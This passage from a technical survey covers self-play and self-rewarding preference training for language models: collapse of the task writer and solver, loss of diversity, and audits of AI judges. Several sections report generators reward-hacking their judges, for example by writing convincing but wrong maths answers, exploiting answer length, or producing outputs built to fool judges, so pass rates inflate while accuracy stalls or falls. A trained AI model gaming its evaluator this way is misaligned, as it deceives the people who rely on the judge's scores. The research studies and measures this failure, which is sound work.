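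The labels became less accurate as the problems got harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Another check, which used Google's Gemini as the standard, gave 71%, 56% and 49%, then 42% in a fourth round. The two checks differ by 14 points in the third round, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but both show a steep decline.

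The four-billion-parameter model's maths scores nevertheless kept rising until the third round, when about half its labels were wrong by Gemini's standard. The scores of a model with 0.6 billion parameters started to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the only cause of the collapse. The result also fits the finding that the kind of error matters more than the error rate.

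Part of the trouble is that the task writer produces more flawed problems as training continues. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check R-Zero's problems for contradictions, missing conditions and similar flaws. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round problems that passed R-Zero's filter, only 27.6% were valid.

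The filter made things worse because flawed problems and hard ones both produce split answers, so both fall within the three-to-seven range. Moving the range to favour high agreement would keep problems where the attempts agree on a wrong answer. In the video question-answering system *Tempo-Zero* (2026), all eight attempts did so in 14.8% of 7,420 groups. R-Zero's filter is still better than none, since removing it lowered the average maths score from 49.1 to 47.4.

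To test whether the flawed problems do harm, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid problems in a set of 1,273. Training on the repaired set gave an average score of 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the original set. They then trained a solver to reject invalid problems and added a check for repeated problems. After ten rounds, this system scored 5.8 points above the base model, while R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. The solver learned to recognise invalid problems from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels, so the better filter again depended on an outside signal.

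*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested self-play on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. Over long runs, the task writer drifted towards problems that were valid but artificially complicated, and these taught the solver little. Adding a third role that scored problems for relevance and naturalness reduced this drift.

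### PasoDoble: a task writer with source material

*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with an answer from the task writer. Its system, PasoDoble, also trains two separate models from the same base. The task writer receives a passage from a large collection of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. The solver makes six attempts and earns a reward for each one that matches the task writer's answer.

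The task writer gets a higher reward for harder questions, which could lead it to supply wrong answers that no attempt would match. It therefore gets no reward unless at least two of the six attempts (more than 20%) match its answer. The solver trains on questions that pass this filter, except those on which all six attempts match. GPT-5 mini judged 73% of the answers to these questions to be correct, compared with 31% for questions that failed the filter, so the filter removes many wrong answers but still lets some through.

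The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial training on format only | 24.6% |
| PasoDoble | 38.3% |
| Task writer frozen | 36.1% |
| One model in both roles | 35.1% |
| No reward for varied questions | 34.7% |
| Random reward, but zero for a wrong format | 32.2% |
| Completely random reward | 0.8% |

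Training the task writer improved results by only about 2 points. A coin-flip reward that required only the right format achieved more than half of PasoDoble's gain over the initial training. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on rewarding correct answers, a known complication with Qwen models.

The task writer also relied heavily on the source text. It copied 40% to 50% of its questions directly from the passages, and in most samples more than half of the answers followed from the passage alone. Without the text, a four-billion-parameter model's score fell from 51.2% to 46.2%, although the two smallest models did slightly better. PasoDoble's gains levelled off after a few hundred steps.

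### From one model to two, and from tasks to preference pairs

Pu and colleagues used the same weights for both roles, so any damage to the solver also damaged the task writer. Separate models should slow the damage, and the available comparisons suggest they do. In PasoDoble, two models scored about 3 points higher than one. In R-Zero, a single model in both roles had less accurate labels than separate models in every round (33% against 49% in the third), and its performance started to fall after the first round instead of the third.

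However, using separate models to write and solve tasks did not stop the decline. An agreement reward depends only on the solver's own attempts, so it can lead the solver to converge on a wrong answer, whoever writes the tasks. In both systems, the two models also started from the same base model, so they probably shared many blind spots. A task writer and solver from different model families might do better, but these experiments did not test that.

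All three systems used reinforcement learning with a reward for each answer, so their results don't apply directly to preference pairs. Suppose a pipeline treats the majority answer as chosen. If ten of 16 attempts give 13 and six give the correct answer, 12, the pipeline can form 60 pairs, each of which trains the model away from the correct answer. Once all 16 attempts give 13, no pairs remain, so training on that prompt stops without correcting the error. The model seems to collapse in much the same way as it does with an agreement reward.

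The filter is harder to apply to preference data. Running a program twice can show that a task has a stable answer, but a request such as "write a poem about autumn" has no program to run. The closest equivalent is to drop pairs on which a judge's preference changes when the order of the answers is swapped. But a judge that consistently prefers the same wrong answer will pass this check.

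## Measurements of contrast and diversity in the generated data

A preference pair is useful for training only if its two answers differ in a way that matters. Several groups have measured how this contrast changes over repeated rounds of training, and how many different answers a model still gives to the same prompt. The contrast measurements come mainly from single models that supply their own pairs.

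### Two early ways to make pairs from one model

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), a method from 2024, starts from questions with reference answers. It marks the reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, trains the model on these pairs, and repeats the process with new answers from the updated model. SPIN needs no judge, but by design its pairs lose their contrast once the model writes just like the references, because the two answers no longer differ consistently. The method also gives the model no way to surpass the references.

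Self-rewarding language models do not use reference answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and forms a preference pair from the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers. It then trains on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model writes and scores the next batch.

Meta-rewarding, a variant of self-rewarding, also has the model evaluate its own scoring so that it improves as a judge. When Jiang and colleagues used both methods as baselines for SPARTA ALIGNMENT, plain self-rewarding did better on 9 of 12 test sets, mostly by small margins.

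### How the contrast shrinks

As a self-rewarding model improves, its worst answers get better along with its best ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) followed an eight-billion-parameter Llama model through four rounds of self-rewarding, in which it judged its own answers on a five-point scale. Because the model's standards could change during training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rescore the pairs. By GPT-4o-mini's scores, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. If that gap were a Bradley-Terry score difference that started at 2, the better answer's chance of winning would fall from 88% to 56%.

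The model's internal representations of the two answers, which are the lists of numbers it computes while processing them, also became more alike. Wang and colleagues argue that this starves DPO of its training signal. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how the weights change, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,(g_c - g_r)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score gap inside the DPO loss. The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$, which is never more than 1, is DPO's usual extra weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The difference $g_c - g_r$ sets the direction. Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, which is the weight change that would make that answer more likely, and $g_r$ is the same for the rejected answer. If both answers call for the same change, nothing is left.

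The researchers bound the size of that difference by the distance between the representations $h_c$ and $h_r$:

$$\|g_c - g_r\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_c - h_r\|$$

The constant $C$ measures how quickly the gradient can change between the two representations. If $C$ stays at 10 while the distance between them falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the maximum size of $g_c - g_r$ falls from 9 to 1. The update approaches zero as the distance does.

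The bound is a plausible explanation, but its proof is weak. It treats answers as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete, and it doesn't account for the fact that the representations depend on the weights being trained. Wang and colleagues also point out that $\hat r$ is close to zero at the start of each round, but this is true of every DPO run whose reference model is a copy of the generator, however good the pairs are.

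The paper's figures show a slowdown in training, although the paper describes the result as a collapse. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.0% before the first round to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after successive rounds.

A vanishing update is fairly harmless, but if the two answers are equally good and worded differently, the gradient can stay large while the label is close to random, and the model then learns from noise. The practitioner who checked the health coach's preference pairs agreed with the judge less often in later rounds, perhaps because both replies had become competent.

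### Rejecting the first model's answers

Wang and colleagues restore the contrast by taking the two answers from different stages of training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model and the original one each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is the worst answer from the original model, unless the current model has written something worse.
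3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of them scores higher than the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
4. The current model, not the temporary one, trains on the upgraded pairs and moves on to the next round.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Rounds | DPO runs | Win rate | Win rate, adjusted for length |
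|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Original model's answers rejected | 4 | 4 | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| The same, plus the temporary model | 2 | 4 | 29.4% | 27.9% |

The full method runs DPO twice per round, so the researchers compared two of its rounds with four rounds of self-rewarding. This equalises the number of training runs but probably not the number of sampled answers. With 5,000 prompts per round, the full method samples 210,000 answers in two rounds, while self-rewarding samples 140,000 in four if it draws seven per prompt. However, self-rewarding uses twice as many different prompts.

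Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers. With the number of DPO runs held at four, the temporary model added only 0.4 points to the win rate, or 2.2 points after adjusting for length. The benefit also varied widely between models. The full method nearly doubled the win rate of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 18.1% to 35.9%, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved only from 32.9% to 33.7%.

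### What a constructed contrast teaches

If the rejected answer usually comes from the original model, the model being trained can meet its objective by avoiding whatever is typical of the original, including habits unrelated to quality. Length is the obvious candidate, since the original Llama model's answers averaged 1,324 characters on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 1,882 after self-rewarding and 2,063 after the full method.

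Comparing raw and length-adjusted win rates gives some indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues ran the full method in seven settings, with different models and judges. The raw win rate rose in the second round every time, but the length-adjusted rate fell in four of the seven settings. The largest drop came with AutoJ-13B, a separate judge model. The adjusted rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%, while the raw rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding sometimes showed the same pattern, with drops of less than 2 points. Old rejected answers may therefore worsen a problem that exists without them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that DPO can exploit answer length.

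Another problem is that the current model may no longer write anything like the old answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the rejected answer can dominate the loss because the loss uses the logarithm of each answer's probability. Lowering an answer's probability by 0.0005 changes its logarithm by about 0.7 if the probability was 0.001, but by only 0.005 if it was 0.1. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely, which does little to correct the mistakes the model makes now. *Rethinking DPO* also supports the suspicion that when the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data.

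G-Zero discards the half of its pairs with the largest gaps for related reasons. The answers in a useful pair are more different than near-copies, but not so different that anyone could tell them apart by style. Training on pairs matched for length would show how much of the gain from old answers remains without differences in length, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

### Counting different answers

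The contrast within pairs depends partly on how varied the model's answers are. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a theoretical version of self-rewarding in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. With this reward, the exact solution for training with a KL penalty raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, two answers that began at 60% and 40% would end at about 99% and 1% after a single round, even if the second answer were better.

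Measuring variety is harder than it sounds, because answers can differ in wording, meaning or logic. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt and used four measures:

- **Wording:** the number of distinct word sequences, relative to the number expected from random draws.
- **Meaning:** the average distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
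- **Logic:** how often one answer contradicts another, according to a model trained to detect contradictions.
- **Effective number:** the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different answers the sample contains.

The Vendi score starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of answers. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of that table after dividing it by the number of answers, the score is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i)$. Identical answers score 1, and 16 completely unrelated answers score 16. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the answers count as about 1.4 answers.

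The measures can move in opposite directions. In a test on story writing, the wording score of an Olmo 3 model rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over post-training, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was using more varied language to tell more similar stories. In SPARTA ALIGNMENT, three automatic measures of variety fell between the first and last rounds, but a language model's rating of the answers' variety rose from 6.12 to 6.42, so a developer who relied on that rating alone would have missed the narrowing.

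### What preference training does to variety

The theory predicts a severe loss of diversity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example with two answers that start out equally likely, where 80% of people prefer one of them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal generator raises the four-to-one odds to the tenth power and gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

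They trace this to the KL penalty, which uses one setting, $\beta$, both to keep the generator close to the reference model and to preserve variety. Their method separates the two:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, which is higher for more varied outputs, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the generator's outputs are unlikely under the reference model. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary KL penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, the two answers in the example would appear 80% and 20% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, twice the usual value, the minority's answer would still appear only about 0.1% of the time.

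Raising $\alpha$ too far lowers quality, so the best setting depends on the task. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest school problems, where a model had 128 attempts, Slocum and colleagues' method beat DPO by 10% and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result.

Measured losses of diversity are smaller than the theory predicts, and preference training is not always the main cause. Karouzos and colleagues tracked these losses across the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage. The table shows how much diversity of meaning changed at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

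| Version | Imitating example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version had already lost most of its variety by imitating reasoning from two teacher models, so DPO had little left to remove. A second source of answers evidently doesn't guarantee variety. The Instruct version, trained on answers from more sources, lost much more during DPO. The two versions are hard to compare directly because Instruct started from the Think model after its imitation stage, and they used different preference pairs. Instruct recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety during its own imitation stage, so new data can partly reverse the loss. A third group of models, which skipped imitation and DPO, kept 93% of their variety.

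Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which are not worth keeping, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was a real loss of variety. On a Python programming test, only 38% remained.

### Models can also be too varied

"More diverse" is a useful goal only relative to some target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

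$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

If people split 50/30/20 over three options, two people picked at random agree 38% of the time. Two samples from a model that answers 90/8/2 agree about 82% of the time, which gives $R \approx 2.1$. The model is too uniform when $R$ is above 1 and too varied when it is below 1.

The researchers tested two Gemma and two Qwen models with about two to four billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, which were compared by structural similarity instead of exact matches, both Gemma models were too uniform but both Qwen models were too varied, with median ratios as low as 0.74. Some of the excess variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs had all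 passed their tests while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

Training on human answers corrected both problems. On the surveys, about 3,000 examples brought the median ratio within 10% of 1 for every model, although small amounts of data first made one model much too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{model})}$, so a KL divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1.

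This remedy doesn't apply directly to preference training, which trains a model to give the answers a judge prefers rather than to reproduce the full range of human answers. A collision ratio of 1 also doesn't show which answers the model gives. A model that chooses the wrong option 80% of the time has the same collision probability as people who choose the right one 80% of the time.

### What models gain from each other

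A model can learn things from another model's outputs that are missing from its own. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) tested this in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?* with three copies of a small model, OPT-350m. They first trained each copy on a different private dataset: general science questions, school science questions or school mathematics. They then trained the copies for 15 rounds on mixtures of original data and answers that all three had generated.

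When generated data made up half of the training data, the models improved on tasks from the others' private datasets. In one case the average loss per word piece fell from about 3 to about 2, the level of the model that had specialised in that task. This means the correct text became nearly three times as likely per word piece. Part of this gain may have come from the prompts, which were real questions from the private datasets.

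The models also became alike, performing almost equally on each task.

Vu and colleagues use linear regression to explain why learning and convergence go together. Suppose house prices depend on size and location, and one company has data only on size while another has data only on location. Each company's first model misses half of the relationship. If each company retrains its model on its original data plus both models' predictions, both models can learn the full relationship, but their predictions are then the same, so neither model can learn anything more from the other.

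Convergence does no harm in this example because there is one true relationship to find. It matters more when there are several good answers, as with stories or advice, or when the models converge on a shared mistake.

The preference-based experiments fit this pattern. In SPARTA ALIGNMENT, pairs from different models differed more in meaning and length than pairs from a self-rewarding model, and a pool of ten models did 19.1% better than a pool of three at following instructions. But by the final round, training all ten on the same pairs had removed most of the extra variety in meaning, while leaving most of the extra variety in wording. In Hernandez and colleagues' panel of three models, which also trained on shared pairs, most of the improvement came in the first round. The models may have quickly learned what they could from one another, but ordinary diminishing returns would produce the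 same result.

### Keeping the models apart

Separate training data can preserve differences between models for longer. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains three answering models and three critics from the same base model. Each answering model solves a problem, the critics revise the solutions after reading summaries of the other solutions, and the majority's final answer becomes the label. Each answering model then trains only on its own solutions that match the label, never on another model's.

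On competition mathematics, the Phi-3 version of the system improved from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0% after the fifth. A single model trained in a similar way peaked after one round and then declined. The group's answers remained about as different in meaning from one another, while the single model's answers became much less varied.

This is evidence for training on separate data, but the comparison favours the group, which has six specialised models and needs all of them to produce an answer. The variety is also between models, so each one could still be narrow on its own. The method trains the models by imitation instead of on preference pairs, and the majority vote they share can still be wrong.

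In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested larger groups with a fixed total amount of data. They split a set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, the copies wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them again. They measured each copy's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

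A single model did best only over the first two or three rounds. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best, or 16 with a larger version of the model. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped, especially with a single model, but hardly changed the best number of models.

Splitting the data among 16 models also means that each trains on only a sixteenth of the text, and so on less text that may have become harmful. Hodel and West recognise this and report that the smaller amount of data does not fully explain the results. They also define diversity as the number of models, so their measure would stay at 16 even if all 16 became identical.

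Groups of two deteriorated much as single models did, with low perplexity at first and a rapid rise later, so a second copy of the same model did not prevent the decline in these experiments. When Hodel and West combined different model families instead of splitting the data, the single model could lose even its early advantage. An opponent from another family may therefore be more useful than a copy, but this experiment measured text prediction and did not test preference pairs.

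## Audits of the judge's errors

A reference-free judge scores answers without access to the correct ones, so it can rate a plausible but wrong answer as right. Measuring how often this happens requires a separate check that is never used in training. Such audits show how the judge's errors grow during training, which remedies work, and whether an opposing model can provide the check that the judge lacks.

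### A check that the judge never sees

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on answers to school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote and judged four answers to each of 128 questions, then trained with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy, not for judging or training. To keep accuracy low, Zhou switched off the model's reasoning and made it answer in a fixed format.

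The four-billion-parameter model graded its own answers to 1,319 test questions. Averaged over three runs, the share it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate held at around 90% and accuracy again barely moved.

The problem was that the judge accepted too many wrong answers. In the run with the least inflation, its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) rose from 65% to 91%, while it accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training. These rates imply that 28% of accepted answers were correct before training and 21% afterwards, when an accepted answer was hardly more likely to be correct than one picked at random.

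When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and changed nothing else, the judge's pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The judge's verdicts, not DPO, therefore caused the inflation. The newly accepted wrong answers were well organised but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were also shorter on average than the earlier ones, so the model had not simply learned to write longer answers.

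### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ its false-positive rate. The judge's pass rate $p$ combines the correct and the wrong answers that it accepts:

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

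The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything ($f = t = 1$). In the run described above, $a$ was about 0.20, $f$ was 0.906 and $t$ was about 0.965, which gives a gap of about 0.72, where the maximum is 0.80.

The bound has to hold because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Only the version that uses the generator's accuracy before training could fail, and only if accuracy fell during training. The formula is more useful for identifying which training runs are at risk. The gap can be at most 10 points when the generator is right 90% of the time, but up to 80 points when it is right 20% of the time.

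The gap can be small even when the judge accepts many of the wrong answers. With reasoning switched on, the same four-billion-parameter model had a gap of only 8.6 points, mainly because about 84% of its answers were correct, but its judge still accepted 54% of the wrong ones.

### Why other judges accept the same errors

If different judges made different mistakes, a second judge would catch many of the first one's. Zhou tested this by giving the trained model's answers to judges not used in training.

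| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimously | 44% | 55% |

If the three judges on the panel had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted $0.91 \times 0.92 \times 0.57 \approx 47\%$ of the wrong answers after training. All three actually accepted 55%, so the panel was barely stricter than the Llama judge alone, which accepted 57%. The figure in the table comes from the run with the least inflation, and the average over three runs was 65%.

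Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. As an invented example, suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If the judges were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these three do so 36.5% of the time because they tend to accept the same ones. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three judges accept 73% of them. No voting rule that counts each acceptance in an answer's favour can avoid this, since answers gain votes by looking more plausible.

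Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73% and left accuracy unchanged. A Qwen3-14B judge that took no part in this training accepted 56% of wrong answers before it and 85% after, a larger rise than when the model trained on its own verdicts alone. A model rewarded for convincing all three judges has to find errors that convince every one of them, and those errors are more likely to convince a fourth.

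The evidence for a shared blind spot is weaker for Llama than for the other judges. Its false-positive rate rose by 9 points, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 75% to 65%. More than half of the drop in its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones therefore came from rejecting more correct answers.

Judges also share errors on everyday requests. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) checked twelve judge models' verdicts against human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge. Choosing judges from different companies would hardly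 have helped, because models from the same family agreed about as often as unrelated ones. Only one person labelled each comparison, so some of these errors may be the annotator's.

### Making the judge answer first

The ordinary judge's instructions told it to solve the problem itself. Zhou also tried stricter instructions, which told the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain. With these instructions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

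Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's worked much better. The generator's answer passed only if the two matched. With the generator's answer visible throughout, the same model accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. Hiding the generator's answer gave nearly the same rate on the full test set, and that version still accepted 97% of correct answers.

A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its error rate on the questions the generator gets wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, which makes that limit about 7%. Under the stricter instructions, its false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so it cannot have solved the problems independently of the answers it was shown.

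The comparison used only 128 questions, with about 90 wrong answers among them, so 1.2% corresponds to roughly one accepted error. The new procedure also made two changes at once. The judge answered first, and an exact match replaced its own decision about whether to accept. Zhou credits the first change, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

In three short training runs that used the hidden-answer version as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reliable reward prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

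Having the judge answer first fails if it cannot solve the task. On programming problems, Zhou had a judge choose the best of 16 programs and then ran hidden tests on its choice. Answering first widened a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. It narrowed an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

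The mathematics experiments also gave the judge an unusual advantage. The judge and generator were the same model, but only the judge could reason through each problem. It solved 93% of them, while the generator solved 20%. If both can reason, the generator's remaining errors will mostly be on problems that the judge also finds hard. The two may then make the same mistakes, much as a solver's repeated attempts can agree on a wrong answer. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. The procedure also requires a final answer that can be matched exactly, which poems and advice do not have.

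### How general the inflation is

The largest gaps all come from runs with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, models that started at 76% to 88% accuracy had gaps of 9 to 13 points after training. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model began at 89%, the judge slightly underestimated accuracy. Zhou argues that the gap depends on accuracy rather than on reasoning itself, so a model that reasons could be just as vulnerable to these errors on problems at the limit of its ability. There is less evidence for this claim, but on programming problems where a reasoning model was right 30% of the time, the gap was already 28 points without any training against the judge.

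Inflation did not always occur. In five runs with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy stayed about the same in all five. When the judge solved the problems first, none of three runs showed inflation, but one of them corresponded to a run in which the ordinary judge had not inflated the pass rate either.

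Zhou's model judged its own outputs. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a separate judge is safer by training two small Qwen2.5 models on similar problems against frozen judges. The results below are for the half-billion-parameter generator, which started at 33% accuracy.

| Frozen judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Late in training | Generator's accuracy at step 150 |
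|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Separating the judge from the generator did not prevent the problem. With the weaker judges, accuracy fell sharply instead of staying flat. The strongest judge accepted an answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter generator that correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds them up to 31 instead of 41.

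Better judges were harder to exploit. Within each family, the generator exploited the larger judge less, but size was a poor predictor across families, since the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers. Wang also asked whether the judge's lead over the generator or the judge's own quality matters. In one planned comparison, exploitation took hold 3.5 times sooner in the pairing with the larger lead, which suggests that the judge's own quality matters, though 12 pairings were too few to settle the question.

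As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. This raised the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points, but the smaller one's gain of 2.2 points could have been chance. So the smaller generator's failure to improve is not evidence against the judge, but a fall in its accuracy to 9% or 2% is. The errors also transferred less than in Zhou's study. Errors that worked on the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly worked on a Llama judge, but errors that worked on the smallest Qwen judge hardly did.

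Letting the judge reason before its verdict may also help, but less than the scores suggest. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), generators trained with reasoning judges scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge, unlike those trained with non-reasoning judges. But the successful generators had learned to write outputs that exploit judges, and these outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge. A high score from a stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that the answers are better.

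### Bias towards related models

A judge can also favour a model because it was trained on text from the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this by training two copies of a model on answers from two different sources, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Both sources then compared the copies' answers. If each judge gives the copy trained on its own answers a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that copy 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is $(60-50)/50 = 20\%$. A score of zero means that both judges give each copy the same win rate.

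The researchers distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that generated the training data: they can be the same model, one can be trained from the other or on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral student had the following average scores on two benchmarks.

| Judge's relation to the source of the training data | Leakage score |
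|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Bias can therefore pass through an intermediate model with little reduction. However, the score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the judges. Neither may have favoured its student, but the score measures only disagreement between the judges, so it would also be zero if both favoured the same student equally.

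Most of these figures come from students that imitated the source's answers. In a DPO experiment, where the student wrote both answers in each pair and the source only chose between them, the score fell to 5.2%. This setup is closer to preference training with an AI judge, and the result suggests that labels transmit much less of the bias than text does. But when two generators compete, the chosen answers often come from the other model, so the student learns from its opponent's text as well as from the judge's labels. The study covered only one round of training, so it does not show whether the bias builds up over repeated rounds.

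Style seems to account for part of the bias. The judges did little better than guessing when asked to pick out their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell which of the three sources had trained the student 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Warning the judge about the bias did not help. On human-labelled comparisons, correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples worked best, cutting a measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

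This also affects how far to trust some of the gains from competitive training. In Tsai and colleagues' re-implementation of DNO, for example, GPT-4o both helped make the training data and judged the final test.

Judges also favour models from their own family without any such training. Mikhailov and colleagues examined twelve pairings of a judge with a related model that had written some of the answers. In nine of them, the judge favoured the related model by 5 to 11 points more than expected from comparison with people and unrelated judges. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, and weakest for safety. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers but marked down those of the older GPT-4, so belonging to the same family does not fully explain the effect.

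### Length, position and self-praise

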